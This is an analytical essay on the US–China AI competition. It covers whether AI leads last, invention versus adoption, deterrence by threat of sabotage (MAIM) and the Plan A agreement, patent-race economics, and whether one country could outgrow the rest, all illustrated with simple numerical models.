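- There is no single prize, because no AI system gives its owner a lasting advantage.
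- Adoption matters more than invention, so a state gains more from using AI widely than from building the best model.
- The United States and China want different things from AI.

Any of these could be true without the others. If there is a prize and China isn't trying to win it, the United States will get it. If there is no prize but both governments believe in one, they could race for years and keep overtaking each other.

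### No finish line

The space race had an obvious end, when Americans landed on the Moon. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, argue that the AI race has no such end, because military capabilities keep accumulating. A state could make its lead permanent only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening it into submission. They think a government planning any of these should admit it instead of talking about winning a race. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, objects to comparisons with the Manhattan Project for a similar reason. Its report *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025) describes AI as a long effort by a whole society, with no clear endpoint.

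Defenders of this claim have to show that leads are short and that nobody can turn a short lead into a permanent one. Arbel and Tokson have plenty of evidence that leads are short. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Competitors also use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

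Sometimes a follower only needs to learn that something is possible. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. The company revealed little about its methods, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked. Four months later DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1. Arbel and Tokson add that o1 shifted the contest from computing power, where American companies were well ahead, towards algorithms, where Chinese companies could compete.

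Some technological leads last. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on chips, in which leaders have stayed ahead for decades. They attribute those leads to factories, huge investments and practical know-how, whereas AI research spreads through papers, public access to models and researchers who change jobs. But AI also depends on chips. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, estimates in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that American companies control about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about ten percent. So the part of the American lead that comes from chips could last much longer than the part that comes from ideas.

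A company could also keep its lead if its customers had trouble leaving. Telephone networks and social media benefit from network effects, where each new user makes the service more useful to the others. Arbel and Tokson see little of this in AI, where users switch between models according to price and convenience. R. David Edelman, a former White House official, similarly reports in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI ‘race’?* (2026) that American companies privately tell him they are uncomfortable with Chinese open models but use them anyway, because they cost about 5 percent as much as American ones.

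Even a short lead could be harmful. In Bostrom's scenario, a few months are enough because the leader uses them to disable the follower's project. Arbel and Tokson call such an attack an abomination and doubt that AI could neutralise China's nuclear weapons, many of which are not connected to any network. Their claim that there is no finish line therefore depends on military forecasts as well as on how fast ideas spread. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, agrees that open models catch up within months but still thinks that the United States and China are in a real race for global dominance. He thinks the other countries can do without a leading model.

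### Invention and adoption

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, developed the main theory behind the claim about adoption. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) is about general-purpose technologies, such as steam power and electricity, which have uses throughout the economy. Ding argues that the country that spreads such a technology most widely gains the most from it, even if another country invented it.

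His best example is the United States, which replaced Britain as the leading industrial economy in the late nineteenth century even though it was behind Germany in chemistry. Historians often explain the rise of a great power by its hold on the newest industries, which at that time included chemicals. By that standard Germany should have taken Britain's place, since its chemists led the world and its companies made most of the world's synthetic dyes.

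Ding's explanation is machine tools, the powered lathes and milling machines that cut metal to exact shapes. British engineers had pioneered many of these tools. American armouries used them to make guns with interchangeable parts, and the method spread to sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars. In 1854 a British commission toured American factories and bought machines for the government's armoury at Enfield. But most of British industry was slower to change, while American colleges trained large numbers of mechanical engineers who could put the machines to use.

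The knowledge crossed the Atlantic within years but took decades to spread through an economy. The case against racing to be first depends on AI following the same pattern, with rivals copying the leading system quickly and adoption taking long enough for skill at it to decide who benefits. AI agents that could take over a job without anyone reorganising the workplace would speed up adoption and make the quality of the model more important.

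Ding expects the slow stage to remain slow. In an interview with the South China Morning Post, reposted as *China vs. USA* (2026), he described a "diffusion marathon" in which economies absorb AI over decades. If he is right, a model slightly behind the best may be good enough for most purposes. Klaassen and McDonald make this point about manufacturing, logistics, healthcare and finance in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (Stimson Center, 2026), though they accept that a few milliseconds could be decisive in some military uses.

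Armies have to adopt AI too. Späth describes a test of Maven, an American system that combines intelligence from many sources to help choose targets. A team of 20 people using it matched the speed and efficiency of a 2,000-person team from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The gain came from building AI into how the team worked, so an army with a better model but no such system would have missed it.

People who think adoption decides the contest disagree about who is winning. Klaassen and McDonald think China may be years ahead. It uses more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined, and DeepSeek's models have reached 260 hospitals. They report that only 40 percent of American and European companies have built AI into their work, but they give no comparable figure for Chinese companies. Many industrial robots also do not depend on advanced AI.

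Ding reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in Future of Life Institute's *Inside China's AI Strategy*, a podcast recorded in 2025. He compared measures of a country's ability to innovate, such as research spending by its top three companies, with measures of its ability to spread technology, such as the use of cloud computing. China ranked much higher on innovation. Ding thinks that judging China by its innovation repeats a mistake Western analysts made about the Soviet Union, whose scientific successes hid how badly its planned economy spread new technology, though he considers China much better at spreading technology than the Soviet Union was. The economist Martin Chorzempa also doubts that China is as far ahead in adoption as many people assume, according to Hoover Institution's *The US-China AI Race* (2026).

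### Do the two states want the same thing?

To learn what China wants, one has to look at what its government and companies say, fund and build, because evidence about the value of adoption cannot show it. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, calls China "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that it takes AI very seriously without making AGI its main goal. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told Congress that Chinese policymakers and most of the industry concentrate on making models cheaper, getting people to use them and building them into machines such as robots and cars.

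Spending seems to support him. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. But Chan also says that Chinese companies can't get enough advanced chips or capital. A company that wanted AGI but couldn't afford the computing power would also work on efficiency and cheap models, so we can't tell from its behaviour what it would do with more chips. China is trying to get more chips through an effort Chan compares to a Manhattan Project for semiconductors.

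Official documents have also changed. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, points out that the five-year plan of March 2026 calls for exploring paths towards AGI and distinguishes it from general-purpose models. She calls Beijing "AGI-curious" because the goal does not appear in the plan's summary and the government still puts practical uses first. Many Chinese scientists think that human-level intelligence will require robots that learn by acting in the physical world, which would take longer than having AI write better software.

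Chinese companies do much of the same work as American companies, even if they describe it differently. MiniMax, which its Chinese peers see as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. A state-backed laboratory in Shanghai reported that its system had found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Qian concludes that analysts who search Chinese speeches for talk of AGI will miss this work, because automating research is useful to a company whether or not it believes in AGI.

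The evidence therefore supports a difference in priorities better than two separate races, and it doesn't show that China is uninterested in competition. Edelman thinks the idea of a race is more deeply rooted in Chinese policy than in American policy, where politicians often use it to justify decisions they have already made.

### What a short lead is worth to a developer

If every system is obsolete within months, a developer gains less by being first and has less reason to cut corners to get there. Suppose first place is worth v a month and lasts L months, and skipping safety tests adds a probability r of a disaster that would cost the developer D. Skipping the tests pays only if vL is greater than rD. If a disaster costs as much as first place would earn in 1,000 months, a two-year lead justifies an added risk of up to 2.4 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for a three-month lead.

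However, a developer with a three-month lead may try to win it again with its next system. Eight such leads would total two years, and taking a 0.3 percent risk each time would add up to about 2.4 percent. Short leads make each gamble less attractive, but a company that insists on always being first could take just as much risk in total. The calculation also leaves out harm to everyone else, which a company may ignore unless the law makes it pay for it.

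If American discoveries leak, the United States has another reason not to hurry, because each advance helps China make the next one. Arbel and Tokson still think an American lead is worth having. They want the government to weigh the benefits of a lead against the risks, as it does with drugs or power plants, and not to treat every safety rule as a step towards defeat.

Klaassen and McDonald argue that safety helps a country compete, because people will not adopt technology they distrust. They cite a 2025 survey in which 72 percent of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32 percent in the United States. But they attribute Chinese trust mainly to decades in which new technology visibly improved people's lives. This suggests that a country can win public trust without the outside testing they recommend, so the example is weak evidence that careful developers will do better.

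### AI that does AI research

Steam engines needed engineers to improve them, but in an intelligence explosion of the kind Bostrom describes, AI systems would design better AI systems, which could break the historical pattern. Qian describes this as the prevailing view in Silicon Valley and Washington, where many people believe that whoever starts the process first will win. If they are right, robots in Chinese factories would matter very little.

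Automated research could also close some of the channels through which ideas now spread. After OpenAI released a reasoning model, DeepSeek knew that the approach worked. A company that used its best system only for its own research would publish no paper, give competitors no outputs to copy and need fewer researchers who might take its ideas elsewhere. Spies could still steal the system, but theft is a less reliable way to learn from a rival than reading a published paper.

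Arbel and Tokson reply that self-improvement gives a lasting lead only if its returns keep growing, and they expect the returns to shrink. With existing methods, each tenfold increase in computing power brings roughly the same improvement, so progress becomes steadily more expensive. Self-improvement would also run into shortages of chips and electricity. China is strong in electricity, though Arbel and Tokson exaggerate when they write that it added more generating capacity in 2024 than the whole American grid has. Chan says that China took four years to add that much.

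As in Gan's model, being a few months behind matters little when progress is slow, so the reply works if progress slows before the leader can use its advantage decisively. We can't tell from past returns to computing power whether progress will slow that soon, because automated researchers would be changing the methods.

Ding answers that better software does not easily turn into power over a rival. His example is Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. The systems were not connected to the internet, so the attackers needed someone on the ground to bring the program in. They also built a replica of the site to prepare. Writing the software was a small part of the cost. Ding adds that AI helps defenders find their own weaknesses, and cites research suggesting that defenders gain more when both sides have plenty of AI. This finding is less reassuring if only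 one side has the better system.

Much of this case predates the latest progress in AI. CNAS wrote in July 2025, and earlier that year Ding called it "fairly unlikely" that a small lead could grow too large for a rival to close, and asked what empirical evidence there was for fast self-improvement. There is more evidence now, as the leading American laboratories have, by Qian's account, begun to automate the coding involved in AI research, though this is still some way from giving any of them a lead that nobody can close.

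In December 2025, Ding was still arguing that implementation matters more than innovation, in Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025). Anthropic's *2028* (2026) took the opposite view in May, arguing that America must stay ahead and has only a limited time to set the terms of the competition. Later that month, Ding's newsletter, ChinAI, ran an issue titled *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*.

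Arbel and Tokson also published in May, before the rapid advances of the autumn. Liu and Widder (2026) wrote *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* in mid-November, after many of those advances, and still questioned how real the race was. They compared the alarm over DeepSeek in 2025 with the American reaction to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched in 1957.

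## The case for deterring a rival by threat of sabotage

A state that fears falling hopelessly behind can sabotage its rival's project instead of racing or holding back. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, based a strategy on the threat of such sabotage. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which an attack by either side would destroy both. If each great power can disrupt the others' attempts to dominate through superintelligence, and all of them know it, none has much reason to try.

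In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney points out that the proposal is partly a prediction that rivals will threaten to sabotage such projects whether or not anyone plans for it. It is also a recommendation that governments make the resulting standoff more stable, so that AI advances slowly on both sides.

MAIM threatens to stop a rival's AI project before it is finished, unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens punishment after an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM with American efforts to halt Iran's nuclear programme. It argues that the threat can work even if nobody could prove who did the damage, because the project would still be disrupted.

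### Why a declining state might attack first

The idea rests on an older theory of preventive war, a war that a state starts because it expects to be in a worse position later. War harms both sides, so there is usually some bargain that both would prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, gives the commitment problem as one reason states fail to reach such a bargain. A state that is growing stronger can promise not to exploit its future strength, but no higher authority will enforce that promise, so its declining rival may prefer to fight while it still has a fair chance of winning. Robert Powell developed the point in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), which argues that a rising state can placate a slowly declining rival with concessions, but that if power shifts quickly and far enough, no concession it can make now will offset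 the rival's later losses.

Suppose a leader and a follower compete for influence worth 100 in total, of which 10 comes in the year before the leader is due to finish a superintelligence and 90 in the years after. They now share influence equally, but if the leader finishes, it takes all 90. The follower can strike before then, with an even chance of stopping the project. If the project is stopped, they go on sharing equally. Whether or not the strike succeeds, each side loses 10 through damage and risk.

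| Outcome | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| The leader finishes unopposed | 95 | 5 |
| The leader gives up its share of the first year, then finishes | 90 | 10 |
| The follower strikes | 62.5 | 17.5 |
| The leader finishes, then gives the follower 20 of the later 90 | 75 | 25 |
| The leader holds back | 50 | 50 |

If the follower strikes, it gets 5 from the first year and an even chance of 45 later, minus the 10 it loses by striking, for an average of 17.5. The leader can offer in advance at most its own share of the first year, which would bring the follower's total to only 10. Both would do better than in a strike if the leader finished and then gave the follower 20. But a leader with superintelligence would have no reason to hand anything over, and the follower knows this, so it strikes.

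Hendrycks and Khoja likewise argue that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia. Delaney finds one possible way around the problem. The United States could train its systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to build a system without that safeguard. Delaney doubts that the United States would restrict itself so tightly.

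The result depends on how much the follower stands to lose. If its nuclear weapons guaranteed it 30 of the later 90 whatever the leader built, it would get 35 by waiting and 32.5 by striking, so it would wait. In a chapter of the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon himself argues that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI and that states therefore have less reason to take extreme measures to avoid coming second.

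### Seeing the rival's progress

A state has to know how far along a rival project is to threaten it at the right time. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that the proposal understates how hard this is. A follower with poor information might attack a harmless project or notice a dangerous one too late. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information makes conflict more likely, but say that this is true of any race to superintelligence and that the inspections they recommend would help. Their reply answers the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it doesn't show that MAIM would work if governments refuse to let inspectors in.

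David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose *Refining MAIM* examines the conditions for deterrence, thinks an intelligence explosion might take only days or weeks, which would leave a rival no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have it taking months to years, and that states could agree on earlier warning signs if necessary. Delaney adds that an intelligence explosion could be too slow for MAIM, since a follower that kept up would have nothing to fear. MAIM therefore works best if an intelligence explosion happens at a moderate speed.

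Some critics doubt that governments would act even on good information. Wildeford (in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*), Delaney and Abecassis questioned whether states have the foresight to consider aggressive measures. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies already routinely spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology. This is a good reason to expect espionage and minor interference, but a missile strike would need approval from a head of government who believed in superintelligence.

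### Keeping projects vulnerable

Hendrycks and Khoja think states can already seriously damage a rival's AI development. The most advanced systems need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to bury easily, the supply chains for the best chips are fragile, and most companies' security is poor.

A leader could respond by moving its work into hardened sites or spreading it over many smaller ones. Destroying hardware would also leave the researchers' knowledge intact, and perhaps copies of their software. Delaney replies that such defences would take time and money, which might let the follower catch up. He counts sabotage as successful if it delays the leader by six months, which is much easier than ending its project for good.

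Good defences could make the standoff more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, a rival could threaten them only with missiles. Under MAIM, states would therefore have to leave their most valuable projects partly exposed. Delaney suggests that MAIM's supporters should want remote data centres, where an attack would kill fewer people, and should not want the highest level of computer security. Aschenbrenner wanted tighter security to prevent theft, although theft would narrow the lead that makes a trailing rival desperate.

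### Where to draw the line

The clearest threshold in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do AI research fully autonomously. Companies approach that point gradually, as their systems take over one task after another. Delaney notes that a leader could keep adding computing power in steps so small that none seems worth a crisis.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure could draw a nuclear response. They haven't said exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. But a company could automate its research without any outward sign, whereas everyone would notice a national blackout. Rivals may also have spared the grid for other reasons.

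If talks failed, a follower could make its threshold clear by acting. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a ladder of escalation that begins with mild interference and becomes more severe if the leader carries on. This assumes that the leader would read each step as a warning and not as the start of a war. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on the proposal, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) worry that a state with poor intelligence could attack too soon, and they call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that seeking total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage would be self-defence.

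How the leading state viewed sabotage would depend partly on custom. States already use cyberattacks against each other in peacetime, but bombing a rival's civilian AI projects would be a much greater step. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but it was already at war with the United States and was not trying to stop a superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as governments understand the stakes, and observe that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

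Those who proposed MAIM have not always presented it as mutual. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which they wrote for TIME, describes it as a way to "maintain strategic advantage" and urges the United States to expand its ability to carry out cyberattacks. A Chinese reader could reasonably conclude that America meant to threaten others' projects while protecting its own.

### Would the leader back down?

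Rehman and colleagues also argue that a threat of sabotage gives a determined leading state little reason to give up its project, because it would then lose the project for certain, whereas the sabotage might fail.

The earlier example shows this. The leader gets 50 if it holds back and 62.5 if it carries on and the follower strikes, because half of all strikes fail. It would prefer to hold back only if a strike had more than a 78 percent chance of success, but the follower would gain from striking at any chance above one third. If the chance is between one third and 78 percent, the leader carries on and the follower attacks, which is the outcome deterrence is supposed to prevent. A larger penalty for the leader would narrow this range, but if that penalty came from the risk of a wider war, the follower would suffer too.

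Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still be useful. It would push the leader towards less alarming methods and make it spend money on protection. A leader that ignored every warning would also reveal its intentions and justify stronger measures. They doubt that any state would carry on regardless, but if one did, those stronger measures would be the conflict both sides wanted to avoid.

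Delaney multiplies three estimates to get about a 25 percent chance that MAIM would work. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China's sabotage would delay the United States by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. These are one researcher's estimates, but they show that someone can find each step more likely than not and still expect MAIM to fail.

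### How likely is a preventive attack?

Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, thinks war is less likely than the theory might suggest. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he points out that AI would have to give some leader a motive to attack, and deterrence would then have to fail. States have had plenty of motives for war over the past 80 years but have seldom fought one. Mueller sees no reason for deterrence to work less well over AI unless leaders come to believe that AI makes the world much more dangerous. He reached a similar conclusion with Zachary Burdette and two other researchers in "Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't", a July 2025 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

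He thinks limited attacks would be harder to prevent than a great-power war. The attacker might hope to remain anonymous, and a threat to reply in kind may not frighten a state that is losing the race, since it would gladly lose its own weaker project if the leader lost its project too. But China might not want to stop American research at all. It could let the Americans make the discoveries, then steal or copy them and rely on its ability to put them to use. Ding expects this kind of contest over adoption, and a government that thinks it can win one has no reason to attack its rival's research.

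*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, sets out the conditions that make a preventive war more or less tempting and applies them to AGI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised their answer to whether the race makes war more likely as yes, "if people believe in powerful AI" (*Import AI 430*, 2025). He saw an awkward choice in this, because teaching governments how powerful AI might become could also give them a reason to attack.

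Beliefs also matter in the numerical example. Suppose the follower is unsure whether the leader's system would be decisive, and expects to keep its equal share if it is not. When the leader offers its whole share of the first year, a strike is worthwhile only if the follower is more than two thirds sure that the system would be decisive. At 50 percent, the follower would get 32.5 by waiting and 28.75 by striking. Enough doubt about superintelligence therefore prevents a strike in this case, whether or not the doubt is justified. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* is more cautious, saying that uncertainty might make leaders unwilling to take great risks but might also make the pressure to act especially strong.

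Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the collection, thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI when nobody knows what a rival has, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in the next chapter that speed itself leads to disaster because competitors cut corners. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) treats the MAIM proposal as an example of the hype about military AI's effect on deterrence.

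### Sabotage as part of an agreement

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, gave sabotage a different role in *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 under a plan called Plan A. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a forecast. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its premise is that people cannot stop superintelligence but can slow it down enough to prepare.

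Under the plan, both countries ban a rapid intelligence explosion and open their research data centres to each other. If the agreement collapses, each can destroy the computing hardware the other has built since the agreement began. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, said in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that the rival might hold a switch to disable the new machines. The countries could also build new data centres abroad, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that a rival could destroy them without killing anyone or attacking its opponent's territory.

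This is meant to solve the commitment problem. In the example, the leader's promise to hand over 20 was worthless because the follower could do nothing once the leader had finished. A follower that could still shut down the leader's computers could enforce the promise. This works only if almost all the important hardware is within the follower's reach. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes how the countries would locate existing chips and move them to audited sites. According to the same interview, about 99 percent of the relevant computing power is in data centres large enough to declare, and a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones.

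Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that deliberately vulnerable data centres could invite an attack. Plan A's data centres could not survive a first strike, unlike nuclear forces, whose survival means neither side has to act in a hurry. A state that feared losing its own data centres might destroy its rival's first, perhaps because of a false alarm. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay on the rationalist forum LessWrong, criticises the agreement for lacking decision-making procedures. The gap would matter most when one side accused the other of cheating and had to decide whether to use its switch.

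Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that the longer the plan lasts, the more dangerous a breakdown would be. The plan holds back software from about 2030 but lets computing power grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the agreement then failed, an intelligence explosion would have far more hardware to run on. The switches are supposed to prevent this, but they would have to work almost perfectly. If only 1 percent of the 2040 hardware survived, there would still be about a hundred times as much as when the pause began.

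### The danger of a visible lead

This complicates Aschenbrenner's argument that a long lead provides a margin for safety. The further ahead the United States seems, the surer China will be that waiting means strategic obsolescence, and the more reason it will have to act before the United States pauses. China would also struggle to tell whether the United States meant to use its lead for safety or for conquest.

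Mueller advises a leading state not to exaggerate the military power of AGI when its rival is already insecure, though he admits that companies looking for investors shape expectations more than governments do. American officials have made little effort to avoid such exaggeration and have promised "unchallenged" dominance.

The leader also cannot make itself safe by hiding its progress, since a rival that discovered a secret project would have good reason to suspect a bid for dominance. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry harder to cripple and prepare to counter an enemy's AI weapons, without counting on either victory or an agreed slowdown. These measures would reduce the damage from an attack, and most of them threaten nobody. But Mueller acknowledges that a state cannot be fully protected and also reassure its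 rival by remaining vulnerable. Every step that secures a lead may therefore make the follower more anxious to strike before the next one.

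## Do leaders stay ahead or get overtaken?

A follower can catch up with a leader by copying it, by finding a faster route of its own, or by continuing to work while the leader pauses. Copying usually takes the fewest resources, but on its own it can only bring a follower level with the leader. To overtake a leader that keeps advancing, a follower needs more computing power, a better algorithm or better luck.

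Distillation is a cheap form of copying, because the follower needs access to the leader's system but not to its code. Published papers, departing employees and spies can supply the methods themselves. A follower with enough chips can also train a larger model. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek's V4, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

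How much ground a leader loses by pausing depends on how the follower keeps up. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, researchers and data from what they get from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models in their work. A follower that could maintain its pace alone would overtake a leader that paused for too long, as Aschenbrenner fears, while one that could only copy would catch up and then stall. tilmanr and Schaeffer think a developer considering a pause should ask how large the gap would become if it paused, rather than how large it is today. They would start by curbing distillation, which may contribute a lot and looks fixable.

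### When a follower gives up

Economists studied a similar problem in the 1980s with models of patent races, in which companies spend money to be first to an invention and only the winner profits. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) found that the outcome depends on whether a follower can leapfrog, or pull ahead before the leader has time to respond. If it can't, the leader's head start may be enough to make the follower quit, even if that head start is tiny.

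Suppose two companies are racing for a patent worth 30, and research costs each of them 1 a month. The leader needs ten more months and the follower eleven, and the leader can see and match any extra effort. If the follower stayed in, it would spend 10 and get nothing, so it quits at once, and the leader can then work at whatever pace it likes. Now give the follower a 40 percent chance of a discovery that would let it finish first. Staying in costs 10 but brings in 12 on average, so it stays. In this example, it should stay whenever its chance is above one third.

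Christopher Harris and John Vickers reached a similar result in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985), where two rivals take turns to advance and luck plays no part. One rival gives up once the other has a strong enough advantage, which can come from being closer to the finish, having lower costs or valuing the prize more. In their *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), progress is partly random. The follower then keeps trying and sometimes overtakes, but the leader tends to work harder, and both work hardest when they are close together.

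AI developers that are behind have good reason to stay in the race. They can't see each other's unreleased systems, so a follower may pass the leader before the leader notices, and a second-best system still earns money. States have a further reason, because dropping out would save them research money, as it does for a company in a patent race, but still leave them exposed to the winner's power.

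### Why a leader replaces its own system

A leader must also decide whether to make its own product obsolete. Suppose an incumbent earns 10 a year from its present system and someone is about to be able to build a better one:

| Who launches the new system | Incumbent earns | Rival earns |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 0 |
| The incumbent | 12 | 0 |
| The rival | 3 | 6 |

If no rival is close, the incumbent gains only 2 by launching, because most of the new system's earnings would replace income the incumbent already has. Economists call this the replacement effect, after a 1962 argument by Kenneth Arrow. It suggests that a leader with no close rival will be slow to innovate and that newcomers will do more of the innovating.

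Richard Gilbert and David Newbery replied in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982) that the incumbent should compare launching first with what happens if a rival does. The incumbent earns 12 if it launches first and 3 if the rival does, so it gains 9 by launching first, while the rival would gain only 6. The incumbent should therefore be willing to spend more than the rival to get there first. This holds whenever a company without competitors earns more than two competitors would earn combined, which is normal because competition lowers prices.

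The incumbent's extra incentive disappears if the new system would make the old one worthless. If whichever builds it first would earn 12 and the other nothing, each gains 12 by being first. Jennifer Reinganum showed in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1983) that the incumbent may then invest less than the challenger, because nobody knows when the discovery will come and the incumbent keeps earning its 10 until then. A challenger is therefore most likely to overtake the incumbent with a system that makes the old one worthless.

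Anthropic's releases in the summer of 2026 fit Gilbert and Newbery's account, whatever the company's reasons were. In June it replaced its flagship, Opus 4.8, with Fable 5. In July, Kimi K3 finished above Opus 4.8 in the evaluator Arena's ranking and cost 40 percent less (Axios, *China just erased America's AI lead*, 2026). If Anthropic had waited, its best model would have ranked below a cheaper Chinese one. A developer can thus stay ahead for years even if each of its systems becomes obsolete within months.

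### The same lag, a growing advantage

In Gan's model, a lag matters more as progress speeds up, and how much more depends on the kind of growth. If capability grows tenfold every year, a leader six months ahead is always about 3.2 times (the square root of 10) as capable as its follower.

Now suppose that capability is proportional to 1 divided by the time left before a runaway point, at which the equation, like Bostrom's, gives infinity. If the leader has T years left, a follower six months behind has T + 0.5, so the leader is (T + 0.5)/T times as capable:

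| Time before the leader's runaway point | Leader's capability as a multiple of the follower's |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.25 |
| 1 year | 1.5 |
| 6 months | 2 |
| 0.05 years (about 18 days) | 11 |

Two years out, the race would look closer than under steady tenfold growth, and an observer might reasonably conclude that the lead hardly mattered.

Both calculations assume that the follower stays six months behind. Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a leader could keep or even lengthen its lead by hoarding its discoveries. In his simple model, every project can use all public ideas plus its own private ones. The project with the most private ideas leads, even if all the others together discover far more. If it also discovers ideas slightly faster than the runner-up, its lead grows. He thought a 30-year lead would have been enough to conquer the world in the industrial era. If AI made progress 10 times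 faster, a three-year lead might therefore be enough, and at 100 times faster, about four months.

Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to speed up less than research. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. England tried to keep its early industrial technology secret and failed, but he thinks a whole economy leaks much more than one AI project.

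He later found a serious gap in this argument. If most new ideas are public, they speed up both the leader and the follower. Suppose the leader is three years ahead when progress runs at one unit a year, so its lead is three units. Once progress runs at ten units a year, the follower covers those three units in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need a lead of 30 units. Keeping a lead constant in time while everyone accelerates is therefore almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead at the old speed.

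A leader could still dominate, because a lead in ideas might matter more than a lead in time. But this depends crucially on where its progress comes from. A leader that relies mostly on its own secret research could keep its lead in months constant and benefit from the arithmetic in the table, while the lead of one that relies mainly on shared ideas will shrink in months as the whole field speeds up.

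### Could one country outgrow all the others?

Economic growth might turn a lead in AI into dominance without a war. Countries growing at the same steady rate keep their relative sizes. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a tentative essay by Tom Davidson, describes how growth could accelerate if AI and robots did all the work. A country could use its output to build more AI and robots, which would produce more output, so its growth rate would keep rising. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect such an acceleration.

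He illustrates it with the equation Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's output at the start and k measures how strongly output feeds growth. Under this equation, a larger economy grows faster than a smaller one. A country that starts twice as large as its rival is three times as large halfway to its runaway point, and 11 times as large nine tenths of the way there.

Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade freely grow as a bloc. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world could outgrow it if those countries traded with each other. A country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks AI could take the United States past half, since a rise in its share like Britain's during the industrial revolution would bring it to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already have more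 than half.

No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be expensive. Davidson imagines a break that temporarily reduces every country's output to a third. A country that produced more than half of world output would still do so, and if economies were doubling every year or faster, it would soon recover. It might not need to cut off trade at all, since it could use the threat to negotiate better terms.

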